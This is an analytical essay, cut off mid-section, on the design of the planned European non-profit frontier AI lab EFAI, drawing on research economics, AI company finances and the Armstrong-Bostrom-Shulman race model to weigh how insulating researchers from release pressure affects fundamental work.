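# Designing a public-private non-profit lab for frontier AI research, and the trade-offs of protecting it from pressure to release

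## The lab Europe has agreed to build, and the terms needed to describe it

The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) is a planned non-profit laboratory for frontier AI research. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and research meant to match or surpass them. Seven European states launched the project in Paris on 2 December 2026, with the European Commission's support. The states provide computing power, private partners provide most of the money, and nobody may take profits from the lab.

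The most capable AI models today come from companies, most of them American or Chinese, that sell access to what they build. These companies do a great deal of research while racing one another to the next release. Universities and public institutes are freer to pursue an idea for years, but most lack the computing power to try it on a large model. A public-private non-profit lab is meant to have enough computing power to work near the frontier, and enough protection from customers and investors to use it on ideas that may not succeed. The case for such a lab depends on whether this protection produces better research, and on what trade-offs it brings.

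### What the seven states launched

The founders are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland. According to the French government's release, Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), the seven are working "with" the Commission to pool public computing capacity and private investment. They presented the project at the Tech Creators Summit, which President Emmanuel Macron chaired. Paperjam's *IA*, a Luxembourg business press report, likewise describes the Commission as accompanying the project, so the Commission is a supporter rather than a founder.

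The private partners have pledged €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026); Paperjam reports "more than" €800 million. The states' contribution is in-kind, meaning computing time, staff or data instead of cash. The only available figure for it is 100 million GPU-hours a year, from Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026). A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour, so this would run about 11,400 chips continuously. The figure needs some caution because AI agents write Le Fil IA's summaries and the site publishes them before any human has read them.

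Some reports, such as Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, give a total of "over €1 billion", but it is unclear whether that includes the computing time. Le Fil IA lists the two separately, as more than a billion euros and 100 million GPU-hours a year, which would mean that about €200 million in money comes from somewhere other than the €800 million pledge. But the same sentence in Le Fil IA says the seven countries are pooling the whole billion, which does not fit with a pledge that is mostly private, so its wording is weak evidence about what the total includes.

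The other reading is that the missing €200 million is the value assigned to the computing time. If the states supply the hours for the same five years, the total is 500 million GPU-hours, at about 40 cents each. That would be a low price for a recent AI chip, though not an absurd one if the public computing centres count only their running costs. Both totals are "more than" figures, so the gap is rough. The separate reading looks slightly more likely. The difference matters for the lab's independence because €200 million of public cash, unlike computing time, could pay researchers whom no company is funding.

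Telecompaper reports that the lab should start operating in the second quarter of 2027. According to Le Fil IA, it aims to study new AI architectures, such as models of the physical world. An architecture is a model's basic design, meaning its parts and how information passes between them. Most leading language models use variants of one architecture, the transformer. A language model learns to predict text, while a model of the physical world learns how scenes and objects change, such as what happens to a cup when a hand pushes it.

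EFAI has a second purpose. Telecompaper places the lab among efforts to reduce Europe's reliance on American and Chinese providers, and the full English title of the official release, Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), includes the phrase "sovereign AI research". The two purposes can conflict. A lab that looks for new architectures may produce nothing a ministry or a manufacturer can use for many years, and most of its ideas may fail. A government worried about dependence on foreign models would want a working substitute fairly soon. A new architecture could serve both purposes if it turned out to be the way to catch up, but nobody can promise that it will.

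Paperjam reports that each state has yet to fix its precise commitment, so the 100 million GPU-hours is a total without agreed shares. The lab has an advisory committee, and Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026) reports that its members include Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS.

### An older plan under a new name

The plan goes back to November 2025, when France, Germany and the Commission announced a European Frontier AI Initiative. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank that has published designs for a European AI lab, discussed the plan in an undated analysis, *Frontier AI initiative*. When CFG wrote it, the launch was due in the first quarter of 2026, and the three partners were promising the best-funded non-profit frontier AI initiative in the world.

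EFAI is very probably the same project, though this is inferred from their similarities. France, Germany and the Commission back both, both are public-private non-profits for frontier AI, and their names have the same initials, with "Future" in place of "Frontier". The earlier announcement also invited other member states to join, which would explain why the number of governments grew from two to seven.

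If it is right, the project has slipped. The launch event came at least eight months after the end of the first quarter of 2026, and the lab should open about five quarters later than the original launch date. The delay is understandable for an institution that seven governments have to agree on, but it is long for this field. CFG itself had praised the original timetable as correct, arguing that the cost of developing a frontier model grows 3.5-fold every year.

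The aims seem to have shifted too. The 2025 announcement, as CFG quotes it, was about developing "models that push the frontiers of AI" and that would be more capable, more reliable, closer to European values and more complementary to human skills. The reports of December 2026 put new architectures first, though the shift may be smaller than it looks because short news summaries leave things out. The difference matters because a lab that aims to build leading models has to keep up with the companies' spending, and EFAI's reported budget makes it doubtful that it could. A lab looking for what might replace today's models can do much of its early work on smaller ones.

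### The argument for the structure

CFG's case for a public-private non-profit runs in three steps. Each is a claim that could turn out false, and CFG, which supports the initiative and offers to help with it, gives no measurements for any of them. (It does give figures on other matters, such as training costs.)

1. A non-profit can concentrate its resources on high-risk, high-reward research. It can try out new research paradigms, which profit-oriented labs have less incentive to do.
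2. Protection from commercial pressure, and from the geopolitical pressure that comes with competition between the United States and China, lets the lab put groundbreaking research ahead of near-term capabilities. CFG calls what the lab would escape the pressure to "release or perish".
3. The lab incubates promising work and hands it over once "private capital can take over".

The claim about incentives is plausible, but it treats being a company and being under pressure as the same thing. The transformer came out of Google in 2017, so a profit-making firm produced the architecture that a lab like EFAI would hope to improve on. But Google was rich, and its income did not depend on releasing a language model that year. One example proves little, but it suggests that pressure could matter more than legal form. If so, a non-profit that depends on repeated donor decisions to survive might be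 no bolder than a company.

The second step concerns release-or-perish pressure, which is the need to ship new models or products quickly or lose customers, investors and staff to rivals. The step holds only if this pressure, rather than a lack of good ideas, people or chips, is what keeps labs from making discoveries. The protection must also last, and its benefits must outweigh what the lab gives up, including customer feedback, from which companies learn a good deal about where their models fail.

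CFG wants the lab shielded from the race, but it also argues that Europe must act urgently or "miss the boat", because rising costs will soon close the field to newcomers. If the lab's founders believe this, they will be working to a deadline whether or not the lab has customers. The two positions are compatible if the urgency applies only to setting up the lab, not to its work once it opens. But funders who have been told that time is short may find it hard to become patient at that point.

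The handover depends most on the other steps. Private capital takes over when a result is close enough to a product for somebody to invest in it, but under the second step the lab is not supposed to put near-term results first. So either handovers come late and are few, or the lab starts choosing projects partly in the hope of a handover. The handover usually happens through a spin-out, a company founded to commercialise results from a research organisation. Researchers who expect to found one have a reason to choose work that investors will understand. How strong that effect is, and whether it does harm, are empirical questions.

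### What the words commit the lab to

A non-profit may earn a surplus but may not pay it out to owners or managers, a restriction called the non-distribution rule. It can still charge for its services, license its patents, pay high salaries and hold shares in companies its researchers start. It can also depend heavily on income from customers, in which case it will face much of the same pressure as a company. The rule removes the owners' motive to take money out, but it does not replace the money they would have invested or settle who decides what the lab works on.

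The Élysée's official release refers to private "investment" in the lab, which is a little puzzling because investors normally expect a return and the rule prevents the lab from paying dividends. The partners may regard the money as a gift. If they don't, their return has to come in some other form, such as early access to results, licences, or a stake in the spin-outs. The terms of the €800 million will therefore be a better guide to how commercial the lab is than the label "non-profit".

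Public-private means that governments and private companies or donors both fund an organisation, and usually both help govern it. In EFAI's case, the states seem to provide the machines and the private partners most of the money. Each side then controls something the lab can't work without, because frontier research needs both chips and salaried researchers.

Fundamental research aims at new understanding or new methods, with no particular product in mind. It only partly overlaps with frontier AI. A company that trains a larger model with a known method is working at the frontier but may learn nothing fundamental. A small team that uses a modest model to show why a training method fails is doing fundamental research far from the frontier. EFAI's backers want research that is both fundamental and at the frontier, which is expensive.

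### Insulated from what?

Here, insulation means any arrangement of money, control or evaluation that lets researchers keep their funding without producing near-term results. A lab can be insulated from the market, from politics, or from early judgement of its researchers, and achieving one of these doesn't guarantee the others. Advocates of insulation often treat it as a single quantity.

Insulation from the market means that the lab's income does not depend on sales or on investors who expect a return. A five-year pledge provides some of this insulation, but the lab still has to hire. The 2025 announcement listed competitive salaries among the initiative's needs, and CFG adds that these salaries are rising steeply. Even without customers, a lab can lose its best people to companies, and it may then come under pressure to produce visible results that keep ambitious researchers from leaving.

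Insulation from politics means that a change of government, a budget dispute or a diplomatic quarrel does not redirect the work. EFAI starts out exposed to these pressures. France elects a new president in the spring of 2027, just when the lab is due to open, and Macron, who presided over its launch, cannot stand again. Having seven founders may help, since no single government can easily dictate the programme or end the lab by leaving. But each government will also want to show voters results from the computing time it provides. And the wish for independence from American and Chinese providers, which helped create the lab, is a form of the geopolitical pressure that CFG wants to keep out.

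Early judgement is the least visible of these outside pressures. It covers annual reviews, publication counts, and grants that run out before a difficult project has had time to work. The usual protection is core funding, which an institution receives for several years and can spend as it judges best, unlike grants for named projects. *Building CERN for AI*, another proposal from the think tank CFG, promises "research autonomy", which suggests a similar aim. (CERN is the European physics laboratory near Geneva, and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has called for an equivalent for AI.) But core funding protects the institution without stopping its director from judging each team every six months, so a lab with no customers and no political interference could still be an anxious place to work.

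EFAI will find this hard to avoid, because computing time is scarce and someone has to share it out. CFG wants resources to move smoothly to the projects with the highest expected value, but concedes that this is difficult because projects take different amounts of time to show results. To move chips from one team to another, someone must estimate the value of unfinished work, and slow, strange projects are most likely to look bad at that point. Supercomputing centres commonly allot time by application, for a named project and a limited period. If the states allot their GPU-hours the same way, researchers will face that judgement before they have run anything.

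## Why profit-driven AI labs release products early and often

The case for EFAI assumes that commercial labs neglect long-range research because they cannot wait for its results. Economists have made a more general version of this argument since the 1950s, starting from the premise that companies struggle to keep knowledge to themselves.

### Why companies underinvest in basic knowledge

Suppose an AI company spends five years finding out why one way of training a model works better than another. Once the company uses the finding in a product, rivals can often guess what changed. Its researchers may also take what they know to a competitor. The company could try to sell the finding instead, but a buyer can't tell what it is worth without learning what it is, and then has little reason to pay.

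The American economists Richard Nelson, in 1959, and Kenneth Arrow, in 1962, concluded from problems like these that private firms will spend less on research than would be best for society. They expected the shortfall to be largest in basic research, because its results are mostly useful for further research, much of which other people will do. For example, Google gained a lot from inventing the transformer, but so did its competitors. After Google published it, OpenAI, then a much smaller lab, built its GPT models on it.

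Nelson also identified two kinds of firms that should be exceptions. A firm with many kinds of products has more chances to use an unexpected result, and a firm without close competitors can hold on to a result until it becomes useful. Google in 2017 fit both descriptions fairly well. Arrow, however, calculated that a monopolist gains less from a cost-saving invention than an inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry, because the invention partly replaces profits the monopolist already has. So the theory does not settle whether competition reduces research in general. The case that it does is stronger for research that takes a long time to pay off, since a firm worried about surviving the next few years will discount those returns heavily.

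Arrow also saw that paying researchers whether or not they succeed would remove the risk that deters private firms, but would weaken the incentive to succeed.

Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, revisited both papers and still agreed with most of what he had written, but he withdrew the idea that basic researchers pay little attention to practical uses. He had learned from studying the transistor, which came out of AT&T's Bell Labs, that a good deal of basic research begins with a device that works for reasons nobody understands. He says this is common in computer science, among other fields. If he is right, AI companies have an advantage in fundamental research that the simple theory leaves out, because they own the devices that are least understood.

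Nelson had also come to distrust explanations of public research based only on market failures. Private firms do too little basic research, which is a reason to want some other institution, but it doesn't show that a lab run by seven governments and a group of companies would do the missing research well.

### Revenue, rivals and computing contracts

AI companies release new models so often largely because a model earns less once a rival has a better one. Leaking knowledge doesn't explain these frequent releases, though it may explain why companies do too little fundamental research. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told TIME in 2024 that there was "a very clear economic advantage to time in the market" with the best model. He added that more time for safety testing before a launch makes the company more confident that the launch is safe, and that time in the market and time for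 testing are "at least theoretically in tension".

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026 and had to publish its accounts, which give an unusually detailed view of this pressure. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports the figures from the amended filing of 2 November. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, about twelve times that of a year earlier. Revenue grew 47% over the previous quarter, compared with 144% in the second quarter. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter.

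The loss isn't alarming, because it includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The slowdown in growth is better evidence of competitive pressure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the original filing by a writer on AI, blames it partly on a "rough patch" in the quality of Anthropic's models relative to its rivals', when users disliked several versions of its Opus model and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. This is one observer's view, and he also mentions other possible causes, including complaints about data retention and a seasonal dip. Revenue still grew by nearly half in three months, so at least in a fast-growing market, a lab that falls behind seems to lose growth well before it loses revenue.

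Rivals also exert pressure through prices. Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic lost about $600 million of revenue to contractual discounts and to price cuts that came with new model versions. Nolan suggests that competitors' price cuts may be the reason. The loss was noticeable but not severe, at under 4% of the quarter's revenue.

The computing contracts are much larger. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within twelve months. At the third quarter's pace, the company would bring in $68 billion in revenue over a year, less than it owes under these commitments. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, writes that Anthropic owes much of its cloud spending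 regardless of how much its customers use, while many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic concludes in the filing, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

Commitments of $70 billion a year, or about $190 million a day, create the pressure to release early. Anthropic saves very little of that money by holding a finished model back for another month of study, and it loses a month of sales when the model is most likely to be ahead of its rivals. The company could keep more freedom to wait by buying computing power on shorter contracts, but short-term computing costs significantly more, and Anthropic names it as the main cause of the quarter's loss.

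Profit-driven labs are under pressure to release products often because they need money to develop their next models. In the first half of 2026, by Kahn's account, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models, four times the $2.4 billion it spent on serving customers. A successful release brings in revenue and raises the company's valuation, and both help pay for the computing that trains the next model. A lab that skips a release falls behind in revenue and then, probably, in computing power.

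Anthropic could afford to delay a model by months. At the end of September, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover two years of commitments at the coming year's level with no revenue. But it could not easily afford to stop growing for several years, because it has signed contracts that only a much larger company can pay for. Although Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against a public purpose, it still has to pay its cloud providers.

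### How a rival reverses the choice of project

A small example shows that even a perfectly patient company can avoid long-range research if it has strong enough rivals, a choice people often attribute to impatience.

Project A pays 10 in one year. Project B has a 50% chance of paying 40 in five years and otherwise pays nothing. The company discounts future income at 15% a year, so it values 1.15 next year as much as 1 today. Project A is worth 10 / 1.15 = 8.7 today. Project B is worth 0.5 × 40 / 1.15⁵ = 9.9, so the company should choose B.

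Now add a 25% chance each year that a rival takes the market first and leaves the project worthless. Project A has to survive one such year and project B has to survive five:

- A: 8.7 × 0.75 = 6.5
- B: 9.9 × 0.75⁵ = 2.4

A is now much the better choice for the company, although its discount rate is still 15%. The rival affects the calculation as much as raising that rate to 53% would, so an outsider who saw only the decision might well call the managers short-sighted.

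B's initial lead was small, and a yearly risk of just over 3% would have reversed the ranking. But the rival can also change the company's choice when B's lead is larger. For the company to prefer B, its prize has to be at least 35 without the rival and about 111 with it. Many good long-range projects would fall between those two values.

The example exaggerates by treating the loser's work as worthless. A company that loses the market may still use what it learned or license it. If the loser kept half the value, A would still come out ahead, 7.6 to 6.2, but by much less. A deeper problem is that the 50% chance of success is invented. Nelson later held that researchers often can't imagine the path their work will take, let alone put a probability on it. A company that can't estimate B's chances may reject it for that reason alone, or fund it because a senior researcher believes in it.

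The same arithmetic applies to a non-profit lab, but losing its funding is a greater risk than a competitor making the discovery first. If a company does so and publishes it, the public still has the discovery, and EFAI has mainly lost time and credit. But if a lab has a 25% chance each year of losing its funding, a five-year project has less than a one-in-four chance of reaching the end, whether or not the lab has competitors.

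### A mathematical model of the race

The project example holds the rival's behaviour fixed, but in a real race each side also reacts to the other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how this affects safety. In the model, teams compete for a single prize, the first very powerful AI, and can move faster by taking fewer precautions.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity and ranges from 0, when the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's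 success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one where no team knows any capability, including its own. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. Against this, it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk *ε* of disaster, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

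*s* = *μ* / (*en*).

This is the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If *μ* is at least as large as *en*, every team chooses total safety. With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the case where each team knows only its own capability and the case where every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

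| Teams (*n*) | Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (*μ*) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The danger falls when capability matters more relative to risk-taking, and when teams mind losing less. It usually rises with the number of teams. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because adding teams then makes it more likely that the winner is capable enough not to take risks. Surprisingly, the danger is lowest when teams know least about capability, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has the most to gain from neglecting safety. Commercial labs are probably closest to the last column, since they can test each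 other's models on the day of release.

On these assumptions, EFAI could increase or reduce the danger. A new lab that tried to beat the companies would usually increase it, while one that merged would-be competitors would reduce it. A lab that stayed out of the race would not count as a team.

The model has one finish line, whereas companies release AI models several times a year and can repair some mistakes between releases. It also assumes that all teams have the same level of enmity and that safety only ever slows a team down. A reader in the LessWrong forum discussion *ai arms race* objects that a system may need to be safe in some respects to work at all, and business customers do avoid products that leak their data. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their model is simple and list several refinements, such as uncertain information and different levels of enmity.

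The model's most important limitation for the question of fundamental research is that it leaves out research. Chance sets each team's capability at the start, so no team can spend time improving it. The model gives good reason to expect hurried safety checks in a close race, but much weaker support for the claim that racing labs neglect new ideas, because a new idea might be how a team wins.

### Evidence from corporate science and cancer drugs

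The best evidence on whether companies have moved away from fundamental research comes from outside AI. In *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi followed 4,068 listed American companies between 1980 and 2006, all of which did research and development and had at least one patent. They linked the companies to 452,297 scientific articles with at least one company employee as an author, and used publishing to measure research and patents to measure development.

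Corporate publishing declined in many industries, with biotechnology a possible exception. Part of the decline came from newer companies that published little or nothing, but companies with established research programmes also cut back markedly. The drop was clearest in high-quality publications. Large firms patented more over the same period.

Arora and colleagues then used share prices and takeover prices to estimate how much investors valued the research. The implied value of a company's scientific capability fell, but the implied value of its patents did not. Yet they found no sign that inventions depended less on science than before. So science was apparently as useful as ever, but less profitable for the company that did it. Nelson and Arrow described this kind of gap between private and social value.

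The reasons the gap widened are less clear. Companies could more easily buy inventions from universities and start-ups, and in one survey that Arora and colleagues cite, 49% of innovating firms got their most important new product from outside. Competition had also increased, and firms had become more specialised, so they had fewer uses for unexpected results. An earlier version of the study, *Killing the Golden Goose?* (2015), linked the decline to globalisation and narrower firms. In the later version, Arora and colleagues discuss such causes but do not test them.

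Society might lose little if companies left research to universities and bought the results, but this works less well in frontier AI because most universities lack the computing power. The data also stop in 2006, long before the current AI companies existed, so they show that companies can withdraw from science for commercial reasons, but not that AI labs have done so.

Budish, Roin and Williams come closer to isolating the effect of time in *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?*, which studies cancer drugs because some need much longer trials than others for medical reasons. A trial in patients with late-stage cancer can show fairly quickly whether a drug extends life, while a trial of an early-stage treatment or a preventive drug has to run for longer. Companies usually apply for a patent before trials begin, and the patent lasts a fixed number of years, so each extra year of testing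 leaves one year less of protected sales.

Budish and colleagues found that private companies invest more in drugs that take a short time to complete and less in those that take longer, a pattern Williams described to Manufacturing Chemist in *Pharma companies 'underinvest' in long-term cancer research, study finds*. They also found that the number of years of life at stake appears large. Their study offers two possible reasons for the pattern, short-termism and the fixed patent term. The patent term would distort the choice even for a perfectly patient company, much as the rival does in the example of projects A and B.

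In AI, the nearest thing to a patent term is the time before a competitor catches up, which can be just months. So the distortion could be worse than in medicine. But nobody seems to have measured it, and measuring it would be difficult because AI projects, unlike drug trials, don't have a known duration. One remedy that Budish and colleagues analyse may carry over to AI. Drug regulators can accept surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements used in place of survival. AI researchers similarly use small models to predict whether an idea will work on a large one. Better small-scale tests would make long-range work less risky for every kind of lab.

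### What Google DeepMind and Meta changed

Evidence from AI companies is more direct, but it consists of individual cases. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, Google's AI research lab, had tightened its publication rules. The changes included a six-month embargo on generative AI papers that the lab considered strategic.

Outsiders lose something when a lab delays publication, but the embargo doesn't show that DeepMind does less fundamental research. Arora and colleagues faced the same problem with their data, since a company that publishes less may only have become more secretive. Secrecy could even encourage long-range work. If results leak more slowly, the company that paid for them keeps more of their value, and six months is a useful lead in this industry.

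Meta's wealth did not protect its research lab when the company's products fell behind. Meta founded its Fundamental AI Research lab (FAIR) in 2013 for open, long-range work. In 2025, after its Llama 4 models were poorly received, it placed FAIR in a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. In October it cut about 600 jobs in that division, including some at FAIR, and in November FAIR's founding director, Yann LeCun, announced that he was leaving. Meta was making very large profits from advertising throughout this period.

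LeCun's next venture complicates the argument for a non-profit. After competitive pressure disrupted his long-range research group, he started a company in Paris, AMI Labs, to build models of the physical world, and in March 2026 it raised about $1 billion from investors. EFAI reportedly wants to study the same kind of model, with a similar sum from its private partners. It is too early to know how patient AMI's investors will be, but their investment is some evidence against the claim that the market won't fund research into new architectures.

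### Lab leaders' calls to slow down

By the autumn of 2026, the heads of the leading labs were asking for limits on the competition between them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed a law requiring risk assessments and outside testing, with evaluators working inside the labs. The government could block risky training, and labs would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

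Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but wants the other measures to apply across the industry. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts this position. A team that slows down alone lets a rival win who may be less careful, so even a team that would prefer a slower race has reason to keep up.

The labs could try to agree among themselves, for example to pause together when a model crosses a safety threshold. But Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that American competition law may deter such agreements because the authorities could see them as restrictions on output. The risk of prosecution may be small, but Felstead says the mere possibility can put companies off. Felstead suggests legislation or official guidance to allow cooperation on safety.

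David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has bent regulation to its own advantage, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge has some merit. Established companies can pay for assessments and evaluators more easily than a newcomer can, and a company with $895 billion in commitments would benefit from having fewer challengers. But the waiting period would mainly affect the labs with the strongest models, including Anthropic. A sincere wish to slow down and an interest in keeping others out can lead to the same proposal, so it's impossible to tell from the proposal alone which motive is stronger.

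Either way, pacing would do little to protect fundamental research. A wait of 60 to 90 days gives a lab more time to examine a model, but a five-year project would still face competitors when the wait ended.

### The long-range research that companies do fund

AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, is the strongest counterexample to the case for a non-profit, because a commercial lab did about as much as one could ask of a public institute. DeepMind worked on the problem for several years without a product to sell. Its 2020 version was close to laboratory experiments in accuracy for many proteins, and the lab later made predicted structures freely available. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

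Companies also pay for interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Anthropic has funded this work for years while competing hard for customers, so it has continued under commercial pressure. The research has commercial uses, since a company that understands its model can fix it more easily and reassure cautious buyers, but much of it is fundamental.

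In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, October 2026). This is a major theoretical result from a commercial lab, but it is weaker as evidence of patience, because a company that builds a stronger general model for its customers can use the same model on an open problem. The discovery required little waiting beyond what the product already needed, and it was excellent publicity.

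AcaWiki's *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*, a summary of arguments by the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, gives three reasons to expect some of this. A firm may need to take part in a research community to keep up with what the community knows. Its scientists may have their own interests and can pursue basic questions within applied work. In some markets, good science also shows buyers that the firm is competent. All three reasons fit AI companies, which compete fiercely for researchers who want to do interesting work.

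AlphaFold and FAIR both belonged to rich companies that made most of their money from advertising. DeepMind did the central work on AlphaFold before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, while Google still had little reason to fear that a rival's language model would damage its business. Meta, by contrast, was visibly losing ground to rivals when it reorganised FAIR. Like the transformer, these cases suggest that the threat from rivals matters more than legal form or wealth, though a few cases can't prove much.

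Despite the competitive threat, Google still funds long-range science that is not closely tied to its main products. In 2025, for example, DeepMind released AlphaGenome, which predicts the effects of changes in DNA. It is difficult to judge from outside whether such projects take up a larger or smaller share of DeepMind's effort than they did in 2020, and the new publication rules make it harder.

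## Whether protection from short-term pressure produces more fundamental research

Cases like AlphaFold and FAIR can't show what the same researchers would have done under more or less pressure. Economists have found better comparisons among biologists, inventors and people playing a business game in a university laboratory. Several of their studies test a theory about how the timing of a funder's judgement changes what researchers try.

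### Why early judgement discourages new methods

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models a researcher who works for two periods and either succeeds or fails in each. She can use a known method with a fixed chance of success or try a new one whose chance is unknown. The new method initially seems less likely to succeed, but if it works once, she has reason to think it is better than the known one.

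Suppose the known method succeeds with probability 0.5 in each period. The new one has a probability of 0.4 at first, rising to 0.8 after a success. After a failure, the researcher goes back to the known method. Her expected number of successes is then:

- Known method twice: 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.00
- New method first: 0.4 + (0.4 × 0.8) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 1.02

Exploring is slightly better over the two periods, but in the first period it yields 0.4 expected successes, compared with 0.5 for the known method. If the researcher's funder looks only at the first period, she should stay with the known method, even though she knows exploring is better over both.

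The threat of dismissal can have the same effect on a researcher who cares equally about both periods. If the funder dismisses anyone who fails in the first period, the known method gives 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75 expected successes, and the new one gives 0.4 + (0.4 × 0.8) = 0.72. Exploring was worth the risk only because she could return to the known method after a failure, and dismissal prevents her from doing so.

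Exploring is only 2% better here because a discovery can be used for just one period. Over five periods, with the same numbers, exploring produces 2.88 expected successes, 15% more than the known method's 2.50. Manso also points out that a whole team benefits when one member finds a better method. With one researcher and two periods, the new method needs an initial chance of success of about 0.385 to be worth trying. If ten researchers can all switch to it after one colleague's success, 0.125 is enough. So sharing results within a lab can justify riskier attempts, even when nobody becomes more patient.

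None of this justifies simply leaving researchers alone. In Manso's full model, the researcher can also shirk, so failure may mean that she tried something bold or that she did very little. The best contract for encouraging exploration therefore tolerates early failure, or even rewards it, and pays well for late success. Under this contract, someone who fails first and succeeds later earns more than someone who does the reverse. Threatening dismissal has an ambiguous effect because it discourages both shirking and exploration.

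Manso also concludes that researchers need timely feedback so they can drop a method that isn't working. On this theory, a lab could review its teams every six months without doing harm, as long as a bad review carried no penalty. Researchers might find it hard to believe that there would be no penalty, which is one reason the funder's commitment matters so much in the model.

Exploration in this sense is broader than fundamental research and includes, for example, a company trying an untested sales strategy. The theory gives reasons to expect a well-designed lab to try more new things, but whether those attempts are meant to produce new understanding depends on whom the lab hires and what it rewards.

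### A lemonade stand with three pay schemes

*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) tested the theory on 379 people at Harvard Business School. Each ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location, recipe, colour and price. In a letter, the previous manager recommended selling expensive green lemonade in the business district, but admitted never having tried another location. The most profitable strategy was to sell cheap, sweet, pink lemonade in the school district. Anyone who moved there had to change several other things before the move raised their profit.

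In the main comparison, three groups of about 50 people each did the same task for different pay:

| Pay | Share who ended in the best location |
| --- | --- |
| Half the profits from all 20 rounds | 40% |
| A fixed wage | 60% |
| Half the profits from the last ten rounds only | 80% |

Of the three pay schemes, the fixed wage is the closest to pure insulation, since nothing a subject did affected it. Subjects on the fixed wage did better than those on ordinary profit-sharing, but worse than those on a deferred scheme that ignored early results and rewarded later ones. They explored a good deal, though less systematically than subjects on the deferred scheme. 55% of them kept careful records of their choices and profits, compared with 82% on the deferred scheme.

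With groups this small, each 20-point step has a standard error of roughly 10 points, so the size of either step is uncertain. But the 40-point difference between ordinary and deferred profit-sharing is much too large to be due to chance.

Ederer and Manso then gave the deferred scheme to two more groups, but warned them that the experiment would end early if profits in the first ten rounds were too low. In one group, the share who found the best location was 45%, down from 80% without the warning and almost as low as under ordinary profit-sharing. In the other, where subjects knew they would be compensated for an early ending, it was 65%. Researchers at a lab with a five-year funding pledge may similarly behave as if they had no pledge if they suspect that a disappointing second year will end the funding.

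The experimenters decided who got which pay scheme, so a difference in talent is an unlikely explanation for the result. The main weakness is that running a lemonade stand is very different from doing science. Ederer and Manso designed the game so that a better location existed and people could find it within an hour. A researcher who abandons a working method has no such assurance, and may spend five years finding out that the old method was the best one.

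### Biologists with longer and more forgiving funding

The best-known evidence from real science concerns the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity that funds biomedical researchers. It chooses people instead of projects, appoints them for about five years, and is lenient at the first renewal. If it drops someone, it phases out their funding. A standard grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) pays for a project described in the application, usually for three to five years, and the NIH is less lenient about renewal.

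In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared 73 Howard Hughes investigators appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards. They weighted the second group to resemble the investigators in their earlier careers, then compared how the two groups' work changed after the appointments.

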